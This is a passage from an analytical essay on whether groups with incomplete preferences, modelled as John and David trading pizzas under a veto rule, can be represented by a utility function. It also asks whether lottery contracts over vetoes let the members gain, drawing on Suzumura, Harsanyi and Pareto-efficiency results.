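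John and David have no such guarantee, because the size of their gaps depends on how much they disagree. The range of bonuses in which they do nothing is 3 units wide between mushroom and anchovy, but zero between mushroom and pepperoni, where they agree. If they hold anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni, they refuse, even though John would gain 2, because David would lose 1. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, finds a similar pattern in individuals torn between several reasonable utility functions, who will give up a unit of one good only in return for a large amount of another. Their gap may be wide however precisely they can measure what they are trading, and finer offers won't close it.

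## Does the answer change when some trades can never be made?

A group's preferences cover every pair of outcomes, but its trade policy only matters for offers that somebody might make. John and David's table has answers to twenty offers, because they could hold any of five pizzas and be offered any of the other four in exchange. If one of these offers is never made, a utility function doesn't have to match their answer to it. Removing a single offer can be enough for a utility function to predict everything John and David do, even though their preferences are still strongly incomplete.

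### A test for a limited set of offers

Suppose we list the offers that can occur, along with the group's answer to each. Every answer puts a requirement on the utility function $u$:

- If the group accepts a trade from $x$ to $y$, then $u(y) > u(x)$.
- If the group declines a trade from $x$ to $y$, then $u(y) \le u(x)$.

A utility function exists exactly when no cycle of these requirements contains a strict step. A cycle with a strict step rules out a utility function because it would require some outcome's utility to be greater than itself.

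For the converse, suppose there are finitely many outcomes and no such cycle. As before, we sort the outcomes into classes and number the classes, except that two outcomes now share a class if the requirements force each to be at least as high as the other. Every requirement inside a class lies on a cycle, so none of them is strict. The requirements between different classes form no cycles, so some numbering of the classes satisfies them all.

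Under the test, an accepted offer counts as a strict improvement. Wentworth and Lorell also let a utility maximiser trade in both directions between tied outcomes. That allowance is too generous here because, if each pair of outcomes comes up in only one direction, a function that gives every outcome the same number would fit any behaviour.

### Three offers that can't all occur

Three of John and David's answers conflict:

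- They accept pepperoni for mushroom, so $u(\text{pepperoni}) > u(\text{mushroom})$.
- They decline anchovy for mushroom, so $u(\text{anchovy}) \le u(\text{mushroom})$.
- They decline pepperoni for anchovy, so $u(\text{pepperoni}) \le u(\text{anchovy})$.

Together these require $u(\text{pepperoni}) \le u(\text{anchovy}) \le u(\text{mushroom}) < u(\text{pepperoni})$. Unlike the majority cycle, this one is not a money pump, because two of its three steps are refusals to trade, so the group never completes it.

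This is the only forbidden cycle among the twenty offers, so a utility function exists if any one of the three offers never comes. The other nineteen then fix the order of the utilities, including the ties:

| Offer that never comes | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | Predicted answer if it does come | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom to pepperoni | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | refuse | accept |
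| Mushroom to anchovy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | accept | refuse (John) |
| Anchovy to pepperoni | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | accept | refuse (David) |

Each function must get the missing offer wrong, because a function that got it right would satisfy all three requirements, which is impossible.

When more offers are missing, a utility function may correctly predict the group's response to some of them by chance. Suppose that John and David never hold anchovy and nobody ever offers it to them. The function can then assign anchovy any number, because we can complete a gap in either direction, as in the construction of the committee. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) derives the same result from an older theorem. If anchovy later appears, a function that puts it below mushroom will correctly predict that the group won't give up mushroom for anchovy, but will wrongly predict that the group would give up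 anchovy for pepperoni. A function that puts anchovy above pepperoni makes the opposite mistake. So a function's accuracy on past offers is no evidence that it will correctly predict the response to a new kind of offer.

### Suzumura's condition

The economist Kotaro Suzumura proved the older theorem in 1976. He called an "at least as good as" relation consistent if no cycle of its comparisons contains a strict preference, and he proved that a relation has a completion exactly when it is consistent. *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* (Lahiri, 2002) gives a short proof for finitely many outcomes, which covers the pizzas. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) shows that when the outcomes can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one, a relation has a utility function exactly when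 it is consistent. A utility function here is a one-way function that also gives tied outcomes equal numbers.

Consistency is weaker than transitivity, which makes it suitable for an incomplete record. If we have seen a group trade $A$ for $B$ and $B$ for $C$, but nobody has offered it $C$ in exchange for $A$, the record is consistent but not transitive. Gorno and Monteiro have in mind cases like this, where an analyst sees only some of the comparisons in an underlying ranking.

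They also describe a version with two relations, one for weak comparisons and one for strict ones, which fits our test more closely. Declined offers supply weak comparisons and accepted offers supply strict ones. Keeping them separate matters if a group accepts both mushroom for pepperoni and pepperoni for mushroom. In a single relation the two acceptances would cancel out and look like a tie. With two relations they remain a pair of strict requirements that no function can meet. (The veto rule never produces such a pair.)

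John and David are consistent if we count only the trades they accept as comparisons, and the functions that fit are Wentworth's one-way functions. If we also count each refusal as evidence that the offered pizza is no better, they are inconsistent, because two refusals connect mushroom to pepperoni. Gorno and Monteiro note that preferences like those of Luce's coffee drinker fail for the same reason, with a chain of indifferences in place of the refusals.

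With some offers missing, it is no longer enough to look for strongly incomplete triples. Add a tuna pizza worth 0.5 to John and 3.5 to David, and suppose these are the only possible offers:

| Offer | Answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom to pepperoni | accept | $u(\text{pepperoni}) > u(\text{mushroom})$ |
| Mushroom to anchovy | refuse (John) | $u(\text{anchovy}) \le u(\text{mushroom})$ |
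| Anchovy to tuna | refuse (John) | $u(\text{tuna}) \le u(\text{anchovy})$ |
| Tuna to pepperoni | refuse (David) | $u(\text{pepperoni}) \le u(\text{tuna})$ |

These four outcomes form a forbidden cycle, although no three of them do. Blocking the trade from anchovy to pepperoni therefore doesn't help if the group can be offered tuna for anchovy and then pepperoni for tuna.

### Which offers count as possible?

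An offer may be missing because nobody would make it, or because the group never holds the outcome it would have to give up. In the second case, the offer could arise if the group changed its policy. Suppose John and David start with a mushroom pizza. John vetoes anchovy, so they never hold an anchovy pizza, and nobody can ask them to swap it for pepperoni. The utilities in the last row of the pizza table then predict all of their behaviour. But if John gave up his veto, they might come to hold an anchovy pizza and could be offered pepperoni for it. To tell whether the members have a reason to change their policy, we therefore need to know what offers they would get under other policies too.

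No single run of the game can show that John and David lack a utility function. We can construct one that fits any run by assigning 1, 2, 3 and so on to the pizzas they hold, in the order they get them, and 0 to every pizza they never hold. Each accepted trade then raises their utility. They can't refuse a pizza and accept it later, because every trade in between makes both of them better off, so if they both prefer a pizza to the one they hold later, they also both prefer it to the one they held earlier. Each refused pizza is therefore either one they never hold or one they held before, so its utility is no higher than that of the pizza they keep.

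We need two runs to find the conflict, such as the earlier sequences of offers that led from cheese to pepperoni and from cheese to anchovy. Some utility function fits each sequence, but no single one fits both. If a group faces a choice only once, we may never get the second run, and then any claim that the group isn't a utility maximiser has to rest on what it would have done.

### John, David and irreversible outcomes

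The most serious choices are often of this kind. xuan, a doctoral student at MIT, raised them in the comments under *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that the case for completing preferences assumes reversible trades and many chances to make them.

xuan's example starts with two outcomes: John is alive and David is dead, or the reverse. Each wants to live, so the group won't trade either outcome for the other. These preferences are only weakly incomplete, and a utility function can treat the outcomes as tied. But xuan objects that this hides something important, namely that neither person would give up his life for the other's.

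In xuan's example of strongly incomplete preferences, John can be free, imprisoned or dead, and David can be alive or dead. John would rather be free than imprisoned and imprisoned than dead, and David, even if dead, would rather John were free. If David is dead, the group prefers John free to John imprisoned, but it has a preferential gap between each of these outcomes and the one in which John is dead and David is alive. In the pizza game, John and David could improve their prospects by agreeing to go through anchovy on the way from mushroom to pepperoni. Here, the equivalent route from John imprisoned to John free would mean bringing David back to life while John dies, then bringing John back to life while David dies.

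If nobody can come back from the dead, a utility function fits all the remaining offers:

| | David alive | David dead |
|---|---|---|
| John free | 3 | 2 |
| John imprisoned | 2 | 1 |
| John dead | 1 | 0 |

The group accepts John's release, whether or not David is alive, and somebody vetoes every other change. The utility function predicts all of this, but its numbers are partly arbitrary. The outcome with John dead and David alive could have any number from 0 to 2, so the possible offers hardly limit how much weight David's life gets relative to John's. The function also ranks John imprisoned and David alive at least as high as John free and David dead, but only because David can refuse to die for John's release, while nobody can offer to undo David's death by sending John back to prison.

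Another commenter replied that reversibility was a distraction, and that irreversibility matters only because it gives certain offers zero probability. Their example was the last row of our pizza table. If John and David know that nobody will ever offer them pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, their preferences are still incomplete, but their trade policy is complete, and we can give anchovy and mushroom equal utility and pepperoni a higher utility.

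The three pizza offers support this reply. They are to swap mushroom for pepperoni, mushroom for anchovy, and anchovy for pepperoni. All three could occur even if no pizza could be recovered once it was traded away. So a group can face only irreversible trades and still have no utility function. In the prison example, irreversibility helps because it happens to remove both refusals needed for the cycle.

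Wentworth accepted that offers with zero probability can defeat the argument in the post. This leaves a weaker claim, that the group could complete its preferences by adding a preference about a trade that will never be offered, and would be indifferent to doing so. The concession is substantial because indifference gives the group no reason to change.

The result of the test changes abruptly when the chance of a trade reaches zero, but the amount a group could gain by becoming a utility maximiser changes gradually. Suppose that only the three middle pizzas are in play and that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the group will be offered pepperoni in exchange for anchovy. The forbidden cycle is back, so no utility function fits. But a deal that moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, without making anchovy a more likely final result, can move at most one part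 in a million, because all of it has to pass through that rare trade. The group isn't exactly a utility maximiser, but it has very little to gain by becoming one.

In an exchange with Thornley, Wentworth suspected that small examples contain many hidden zeros, meaning offers that have no chance of being made, and expected these to matter much less in a larger world with more opportunities to trade. This seems right for goods that people buy and sell every day. But xuan thinks irreversible choices between incommensurable options are common, such as how to live and what sort of society to live in. More traders wouldn't make a death reversible, and they probably wouldn't let a seventy-year-old exchange one whole career for another.

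A further comment proposed getting round the problem by replacing "John is dead" with "John dies tomorrow" and trading today. While both men are alive, they can swap plans, including in ways that would later require bringing a dead man back to life. This restores the forbidden cycle and, with it, the possible gains from a deal. But it works only for events that people foresee and can still prevent, and only if the person who does badly out of the deal goes through with it.

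### The rescue boat

xuan also questioned whether the important offers really do have zero probability. John and David are slowly dying on a desert island, and a boat may come that can save only one of them. Neither cares about the other. xuan expects that neither would agree to let only the other be rescued, and that bargaining would fail and one would kill the other.

What the veto rule implies depends on whether it requires that nobody loses and somebody gains, or that everybody gains:

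| Offer | John | David | If nobody may lose | If everybody must gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both die → John saved | gains | no change | accept | refuse |
| Both die → David saved | no change | gains | accept | refuse |
| John saved → David saved | loses | gains | refuse | refuse |
| David saved → John saved | gains | loses | refuse | refuse |

If nobody may lose, the two rescues are tied and both rank above letting both men die, so utilities of 1, 1 and 0 fit. The first man offered a place gets it, and he will veto any later proposal to swap. If everybody must gain, all three outcomes are tied. The group turns down both rescues and the boat leaves empty, as a constant utility function predicts. The commenter who had raised zero probabilities pointed out that this group has two mutually exclusive aims rather than strongly incomplete preferences, which is correct for these three outcomes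 under either reading.

It stops being correct if John and David can agree, before the boat arrives, to toss a coin for the place. Each would go from certain death to an even chance of living, so both would gain and the group would accept under either reading, provided the result binds them. If nobody may lose, the toss is just another outcome tied with the two rescues.

If everybody must gain, the toss creates a strongly incomplete triple. The group prefers the toss to both men dying, but has a gap between John's rescue and each of these. Suppose John is already in the boat when someone proposes a toss, and he refuses. A utility function would then have to rank the toss no higher than John's rescue, John's rescue no higher than both dying, and both dying below the toss, which is impossible. If nobody can propose a toss once a man is aboard, a utility function can give the toss 1 and everything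 else 0. But this isn't an expected utility function, which would give the toss the average of the two rescues' utilities, 0, and wrongly predict that John and David would turn it down.

Under the more permissive reading, adding supplies makes the group's preferences strongly incomplete. Suppose the boat can also save John and give him a crate of supplies. John prefers this to being saved without them, and David, who dies either way, is no worse off. But David won't give up his own place to let John have both a rescue and a crate. The group now prefers "John saved, with supplies" to "John saved", but has a gap between "David saved" and each of them. The crate is a small improvement like the one in Raz's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

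While the boat is on the beach, the captain can offer John the crate, ask him to give up his place to David, or ask David to give up his place to John with the crate. No utility function fits all three answers. Once the boat has sailed with one man aboard, nobody can propose a swap, though someone might still give John supplies. Utilities of 0 for both dying, 1 for either rescue and 2 for John's rescue with supplies then predict every remaining choice, even though John and David's preferences have not changed.

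### What a function that ignores who is saved can explain

Without the crate, and if nobody may lose, the utility function counts survivors. It correctly predicts that the group will accept either rescue and refuse to exchange one man for the other, so it reproduces the refusals that xuan wanted to represent.

But the utility function doesn't explain why John and David refuse to swap places. They refuse because one of them would die, yet the function gives the same result for a group that doesn't care which of them lives. It also doesn't help a captain decide whom to take or how to weight the coin. It gives a toss that favours John nine to one the same value as a fair toss, although David would much prefer the fair one.

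We can keep more of this information by recording John's and David's utilities separately, as in the original pizza table. We can then see who would object to each swap, and still predict the group's answers when the captain brings out the crate.

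## Can the members gain by giving up some of their vetoes?

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes the switch from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell propose that the two sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on trading mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on trading anchovy for pepperoni. John then risks ending up with an anchovy pizza, and David risks losing one he would have kept. But if the first trade brings in as much anchovy as the second takes away, the only overall change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both want.

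The two trades won't usually balance by themselves. If people offer pepperoni for anchovy much more often than they offer anchovy for mushroom, David loses a lot of anchovy and gets little back. The contract therefore has John and David draw random numbers when they sign to decide which of the two vetoes they give up. The probabilities are chosen to keep the chance of ending up with anchovy the same.

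### The pizza game in numbers

Suppose John and David start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. (If somebody offers the pizza they already have, nothing changes.) This gives 125 equally likely sequences of offers.

Under the veto rule, a group holding mushroom keeps it after three of the five possible offers, and moves to pepperoni or sausage after the other two. A group holding pepperoni or anchovy gives it up only for sausage. We can use this to follow the chances from one offer to the next:

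| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one offer (out of 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two offers (out of 25) | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| After three offers (out of 125) | 1 | 13 | 29 | 21 | 61 |

The same calculation works if one or both of them give up their vetoes. The chances here are again out of 125, and the last two columns give each member's expected utility:

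| Who gives up the veto | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 13 | 29 | 21 | 61 | 3.024 | 3.024 |
| John only | 1 | 7 | 28 | 28 | 61 | 2.960 | 3.128 |
| David only | 1 | 13 | 37 | 13 | 61 | 3.152 | 2.960 |
| Both | 1 | 7 | 37 | 19 | 61 | 3.104 | 3.056 |
| John always, David with probability 7/9 | 1 | 7 | 35 | 21 | 61 | 3.072 | 3.072 |

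The last row shows the lottery contract. If John always gives up his veto, the chance of anchovy is 28 in 125 when David keeps his and 19 in 125 when David gives his up. To bring it back to 21 in 125, David has to give up his veto with probability $q$, where $28 - 9q = 21$, so $q = 7/9$. The contract then moves 6 of the 125 cases from mushroom to pepperoni and doesn't change the rest. Both members gain a small amount, 0.048, without any new pizzas or better offers.

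Each of them would do better still if only the other gave up a veto, so the contract has to bind them.

### Why suitable probabilities exist

Wentworth and Lorell's general argument covers any strongly incomplete triple, where $B \succ A$ and $C$ is the outcome with the two gaps. Let $p$ be the probability that the members agree to accept $C$ for $A$, and $q$ the probability that they agree to accept $B$ for $C$. (In a larger group, several members may have to give up a veto to open one of these trades.) Let $f(p,q)$ be the chance that they finish with $C$. It goes up with $p$, which opens a way into $C$, and down with $q$, which opens a way out. It also changes continuously. For the pizzas, if John and David draw separately, it is

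$$f(p,q) = \frac{21 + 7p - 8q - pq}{125}.$$

We find the right probabilities as follows.

1. Set $p$ and $q$ to 1, and compare the chance of $C$ with its original value. For the pizzas it falls from 21 to 19.
2. If it has fallen, keep $p = 1$ and reduce $q$. At $q = 0$ the chance of $C$ is above its original value, because the group has a new way into $C$ and no new way out. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous quantity that is above a target at one end and below it at the other must hit the target somewhere in between.
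3. If it has risen, keep $q = 1$ and reduce $p$ instead. At $p = 0$ the group has only the new way out, so the chance of $C$ is below its original value, and some $p$ in between restores it.

The chance of $C$ hasn't changed, so if the trades don't affect outcomes outside the triple, the final chance of $B$ must have risen by as much as the final chance of $A$ fell.

One of the two probabilities always equals 1, so at least one member gives up his veto whatever they draw, and the group no longer has a strongly incomplete triple. With probability 7/9, John and David both give up their vetoes, and the group ranks pepperoni above anchovy above mushroom. With probability 2/9, only John gives up his. The group then prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and pepperoni, which a utility function can treat as a tie.

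They could also wait to hold the lottery until each offer of pepperoni for anchovy arrives. David would then have to accept each offer with probability 0.757, and the final chances of the five pizzas would be the same as under the contract.

### When is the lottery worth having?

John and David don't need a lottery to gain. If they both always give up their vetoes, John gets 3.104 and David gets 3.056, and both figures are above 3.024. John likes this contract better than the lottery and David likes it less. (How they might choose between contracts is a bargaining problem, which comes later.)

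The lottery's advantage is that it works whatever the sizes of their utilities, as long as the rankings stay the same. Each member gains $6/125$ of the difference between pepperoni and mushroom, which is positive for anyone who prefers pepperoni. If both always give up their vetoes, David's gain is instead

$$\frac{6\,[u(\text{pepperoni}) - u(\text{mushroom})] - 2\,[u(\text{anchovy}) - u(\text{pepperoni})]}{125}.$$

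He loses if his preference for anchovy over pepperoni is more than three times as strong as his preference for pepperoni over mushroom. For example, if mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy and sausage were worth 1, 2, 7 and 8 to him, he would lose 0.032.

A contract that helps under all such utilities has to leave the chance of anchovy unchanged. David might care almost only about getting anchovy or sausage, and John might care almost only about avoiding anchovy and cheese. The vetoes already give them sausage as often as possible and cheese as rarely as possible, so any fall in the chance of anchovy could hurt David, and any rise could hurt John.

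To write the lottery contract, John and David need to know only how each of them ranks the pizzas and how likely the offers are. To be sure that both gain without a lottery, they also need to know how much David likes anchovy, which he has a reason to exaggerate.

### Efficient plans maximise a weighted sum

A plan is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other available plan gives one member more without giving another less. The veto rule isn't efficient in the pizza game, since the lottery contract gives both members more. Efficient plans have a simple mathematical form, which explains why contracts tend to turn a group into a utility maximiser.

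Plot every plan as a point, with John's expected utility on the horizontal axis and David's on the vertical axis. If the members can toss a weighted coin between two plans, they can reach every point on the straight line between them. The available points therefore form a convex set, which has no dents or holes. Now take an efficient plan. No available point is better for both members, so the region up and to the right of the plan is empty. We can then draw a straight line through the plan that has all the available points on or below it. This is the supporting line, and its equation has the form

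$$w_J \cdot (\text{John's expected utility}) + w_D \cdot (\text{David's expected utility}) = \text{constant},$$

where neither weight is negative. No available plan gives a higher value of the left-hand side, so the efficient plan maximises this weighted sum. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use this argument for a machine that acts on behalf of several people, and call the result the Polytope Lemma.

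If John and David agree about the chances of every offer, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is also the expected value of one utility function, $w_J u_J + w_D u_D$. An efficient group with shared beliefs can therefore act as a single expected utility maximiser. (Differing beliefs break this last step, and they come up later among the obstacles to an agreement.)

Critch and Russell also state the converse of their lemma, that every plan that maximises such a sum is efficient. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that this can fail when one of the weights is zero. Suppose that David's weight is zero and somebody brings back the olive pizza, which is worth 2 to John and 2 to David. Mushroom is also worth 2 to John, so a plan that maximises his utility alone might choose mushroom when olive was available, although David would prefer olive. We can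 fix this by maximising in rounds. We first maximise John's utility and then, among the plans that tie, maximise a sum that gives both of them positive weight. Che and colleagues prove that the efficient plans are exactly those left after some sequence of such rounds in which the last round gives every member a positive weight. The pizza game needs only one round, because the available points form a polygon and every efficient point on a polygon maximises a sum with positive weights.

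### The weights behind the lottery contract

Give John a weight of $t$ and David a weight of $1-t$. The weighted utilities are then 0 for cheese, $1+t$ for mushroom, $2+t$ for pepperoni, $3-2t$ for anchovy and 4 for sausage. Since the offers don't depend on what they are holding, the best plan for any such utility function is to keep the best pizza they have seen so far. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, only three strict rankings come up:

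| John's weight | Ranking of the middle three | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | 7 | 19 | 37 | 2.816 | 3.200 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | 7 | 37 | 19 | 3.104 | 3.056 |
| Above 2/3 | pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | 19 | 37 | 7 | 3.200 | 2.864 |

The first ranking is David's own and the last is John's. The middle one results if both always give up their vetoes. These three plans are the corners of the efficient edge, and the other efficient points lie on the two straight lines that join the middle corner to the other two.

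The lottery contract lies on the line between the first two, where $t = 1/3$. It maximises

$$\frac{u_J + 2u_D}{3},$$

which makes mushroom worth 4/3 and ties pepperoni with anchovy at 7/3. The contract scores 3.072 on this measure, as do the first two plans in the table, while the veto rule scores 3.024. The tie also explains why David's lottery does no harm. Whether he keeps his veto or gives it up, the group is choosing between two pizzas that this utility function counts as equally good.

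Utility scales are arbitrary, so the weights don't mean that David matters twice as much. If we doubled all of David's numbers, the same contract would give the two of them equal weight.

The lottery contract mixes two fixed plans, and a pair of members never needs more than two. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a version of this for long-running decision problems with $K$ objectives. The best plan is a mixture of at most $K$ efficient deterministic plans, even if the planner maximises an increasing function of the objectives other than a weighted sum. The lottery also needs only one draw, at the start. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes plans that pick one fixed policy by lottery and then stick to it, and reports that these cover the whole efficient frontier when future rewards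 are discounted.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached a weighted sum by a different argument. His theorem, which goes back to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), assumes that the individuals and the group all rank gambles by expected utility. It also assumes that the group follows the Pareto principle: if a gamble is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

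Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both of them like coconuts least. Compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob gets a strawberry |

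In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good. If the group ranks gambles by expected utility, the values of the two outcomes in the first row must therefore have the same sum as those in the second. If two coconuts have value zero, then giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is worth as much as giving only Ann her apple plus giving only Bob his strawberry. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group has to follow her preferences over gambles, so its utility is proportional to hers. The same holds for Bob.

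Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group can already rank every pair of gambles, which John and David can't do. So it shows what their utility function would look like if they had one, but doesn't give them a reason to adopt one. The supporting-line argument assumes less about the group, only that it has found an efficient plan.

*Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) studies rules between the veto rule and a single weighted sum. Under these rules, a group prefers one option to another if every weighted sum in some set ranks it higher. If the set contains all possible weights, this is the veto rule. With fewer weights, the group has fewer gaps. Suppose John and David agree only that John's weight should be between 0.4 and 0.6. Every weight in that range puts pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so they have ranked all five pizzas without settling on a single weight. They would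 still have gaps involving gambles. At 0.4, anchovy beats an even chance of mushroom or pepperoni by 2.2 to 1.9, but at 0.6 it loses by 1.8 to 2.1.

### A group that knows where it starts

Wentworth and Lorell claim that any strongly incomplete preferences leave room for a strict improvement. But in the pizza game, both members can gain only if they start with cheese.

If they start with mushroom, under the veto rule they trade it for pepperoni or sausage, and trade pepperoni only for sausage. John would make the same choices if he were alone. The veto rule therefore already gives him the best result these offers allow, and any contract that changed that result would leave him worse off. The same is true if they start with pepperoni. If they start with anchovy, they keep it until they are offered sausage, which is David's ideal plan. Every trade in the table is still possible in all of these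 games, and their preferences are as strongly incomplete as before.

The proof fails here in its third step. A group that starts with mushroom never holds anchovy under the veto rule, so the chance of anchovy is already zero and can't be lowered. Only $p = 0$ keeps it at zero, and that leaves John's veto in place. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this exception, as well as the one for offers that never come.

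John and David can again gain by giving up vetoes if they sign an agreement before they know which topping they will start with. Suppose a coin toss will give them either mushroom or anchovy, followed by the usual three offers. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 14/23, the chance of anchovy stays the same and 7.6% of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni. After the toss, John would like to cancel the agreement if they got mushroom, and David would if they got anchovy.

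### A worse pizza can be worth more

In the original game, an offer replaces whatever John and David are holding, whereas in most markets people offer one particular thing in exchange for another. Wentworth and Lorell say they chose the game's rule to keep the preferences easy to interpret.

Their example is a neighbourhood full of vegetarians who want to swap sausage pizzas for mushroom ones. Mushroom then has a high instrumental value, meaning that it is useful for getting something else, although neither John nor David much wants to eat it. Suppose that sausage is available only in exchange for mushroom, and that the game is otherwise the same. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 3/4, the chance of anchovy again stays the same:

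| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 8 | 19 | 49 | 39 | 10 |
| Lottery contract | 8 | 12 | 57 | 39 | 9 |

This time the contract also makes them less likely to end up with sausage, because the group sometimes trades away the mushroom pizza it could have exchanged for a sausage one. With the original utilities, both still gain. But if sausage were worth 11 to each of them instead of 4, both would lose, John by 0.008 and David by 0.016. The contract still balances the anchovy, but it no longer helps them under every set of utilities with the same rankings.

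Wentworth and Lorell anticipate this problem and replace each member's utilities with a value function, which gives the utility the member can expect from holding each pizza, including what the group may later trade it for. If sausage is worth 11 and one offer remains, holding mushroom is worth 4.0 to John and 3.2 to David, while holding pepperoni is worth only 3 and 2. So both should want to keep the mushroom until the last offer. Once no offers remain, they both prefer pepperoni again. The argument then has to treat mushroom with one offer left, mushroom with two offers left, and so on as separate options, and a contract has to say what the group will do at each point.

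This makes the conclusion more plausible but also less simple. A group that follows such a contract may refuse to trade mushroom for pepperoni at noon and accept the same trade an hour later. It can still be maximising one utility function over final pizzas, but an observer would need to know which offers the group expected to infer that function from its trades.

### Members who plan ahead

The story is also odd because John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but once trading starts they judge each offer only by how much they would like to eat the pizza. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia. They suggest that it can happen when something else sets the preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution, or neural network training. They also suggest making the members look ahead throughout.

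We can try this in the original game, where offers again replace whatever pizza they hold and sausage is again worth 4. With one offer left, holding each pizza under the veto rule is worth:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| David | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

John would now rather hold cheese than anchovy, because David will agree to swap cheese for mushroom or pepperoni next but would veto swapping anchovy for either. David would rather hold cheese than mushroom, because John will let him swap cheese for anchovy but not mushroom for anchovy. They have the same preferences with two offers left. So they veto everything except pepperoni and sausage for the first two offers, and will swap cheese for any other topping only on the last offer.

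The final chances, out of 125, become 9 for cheese, 9 for mushroom, 37 for pepperoni, 9 for anchovy and 61 for sausage. John and David are now nine times as likely to end up with the pizza they both like least. John's expected utility rises slightly to 3.056, but David's falls to 2.832. The lottery contract gives each of them 3.072, so both would still sign it, and David would gain five times as much from it as when neither looked ahead.

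Foresight therefore strengthens the case for a contract in this game, though the contract has to cover more. Suppose the draw lets David keep his veto on trading anchovy for pepperoni. With one more offer to come, John still values cheese at 2.0 and anchovy at 1.6, so he has a reason to veto a swap from cheese to anchovy that he would have accepted before. To get the results in the table, they have to agree on what they will do with every offer. Wentworth and Lorell end up in a similar place, suggesting that it may be better to treat the commitments as policies than as fixed preferences. (Whether a single agent that plans ahead needs any of this is a separate question, which comes up later.)

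### Offers that arrive at different rates

A commenter under the post objected that the lottery leaves too much to chance. In the commenter's example, $A$, $B$ and $C$ again form a strongly incomplete triple with $B \succ A$. The group can only be offered $C$ for $A$ or $B$ for $C$. Offers arrive at random times (as a Poisson process), and $B$ for $C$ comes up three times as often as $C$ for $A$. The commenter took the contract to mean that the group always trades $A$ for $C$, but trades $C$ for $B$ with probability 1/3. If the group starts with $A$ and gets one offer of each kind in that order, it will reach $B$ only a third of the time. Otherwise it misses a gain it could have had for certain, so the commenter concluded that the contract removes strong incompleteness only some of the time.

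Wentworth replied that they had not meant to describe the best contract. They argue that strongly incomplete preferences always allow at least one contract that makes every member better off, so a group with no improvements left can't have such preferences. Some other contract may do better than the lottery. This is a fair answer, apart from the exceptions for groups that never hold one of the outcomes.

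The commenter's conclusion also doesn't follow. In the other two thirds of cases, the group accepts $C$ for $A$ and refuses $B$ for $C$. It prefers both $B$ and $C$ to $A$ and has a gap between $B$ and $C$, so a utility function can assign them the same value. The group misses the move to $B$, but some member prefers $C$ to $B$ and would have been worse off with $B$.

A probability of 1/3 balances the rates of the two offers, but the contract has to leave the final chance of $C$ unchanged, and that chance also depends on what the group holds. Suppose the group is equally likely to start with $A$ or $C$, and receives on average one offer of the first kind and three of the second. The probability then has to be about 0.44. With that probability, the contract raises the chance of finishing with $B$ from zero to 32% and lowers the chance of finishing with $A$ by the same amount. If the group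 is certain to start with $A$, no probability works, for the same reason as when John and David start with mushroom.

Under the veto rule, this group refuses every offer it can get, because nobody offers it $B$ for $A$ directly. A utility function that gives all three outcomes the same number predicts its behaviour perfectly, yet its members can all gain from a contract. By contrast, when John and David start with mushroom, they have nothing to gain from one, even though no utility function fits their whole trade policy.

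## What can stop the members from reaching such an agreement?

When John and David start with cheese, the lottery contract raises each one's expected utility from 3.024 to 3.072. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if members can write any contract they like, the group will settle for a worse plan than it could have had only if bargaining breaks down. Bargaining can break down in several ordinary ways, and a small obstacle may be enough when each member stands to gain only 0.048.

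### John expects different offers

Suppose John thinks nobody will ever offer them pepperoni while they hold an anchovy pizza, and David still thinks all five toppings are equally likely. Then John gains nothing from David's promise to accept such an offer. He expects the contract to bring only more anchovy, which would lower his expected utility from 3.024 to 2.960. Changing the probabilities in the lottery doesn't help, because any chance of giving up his own veto lowers his expected utility.

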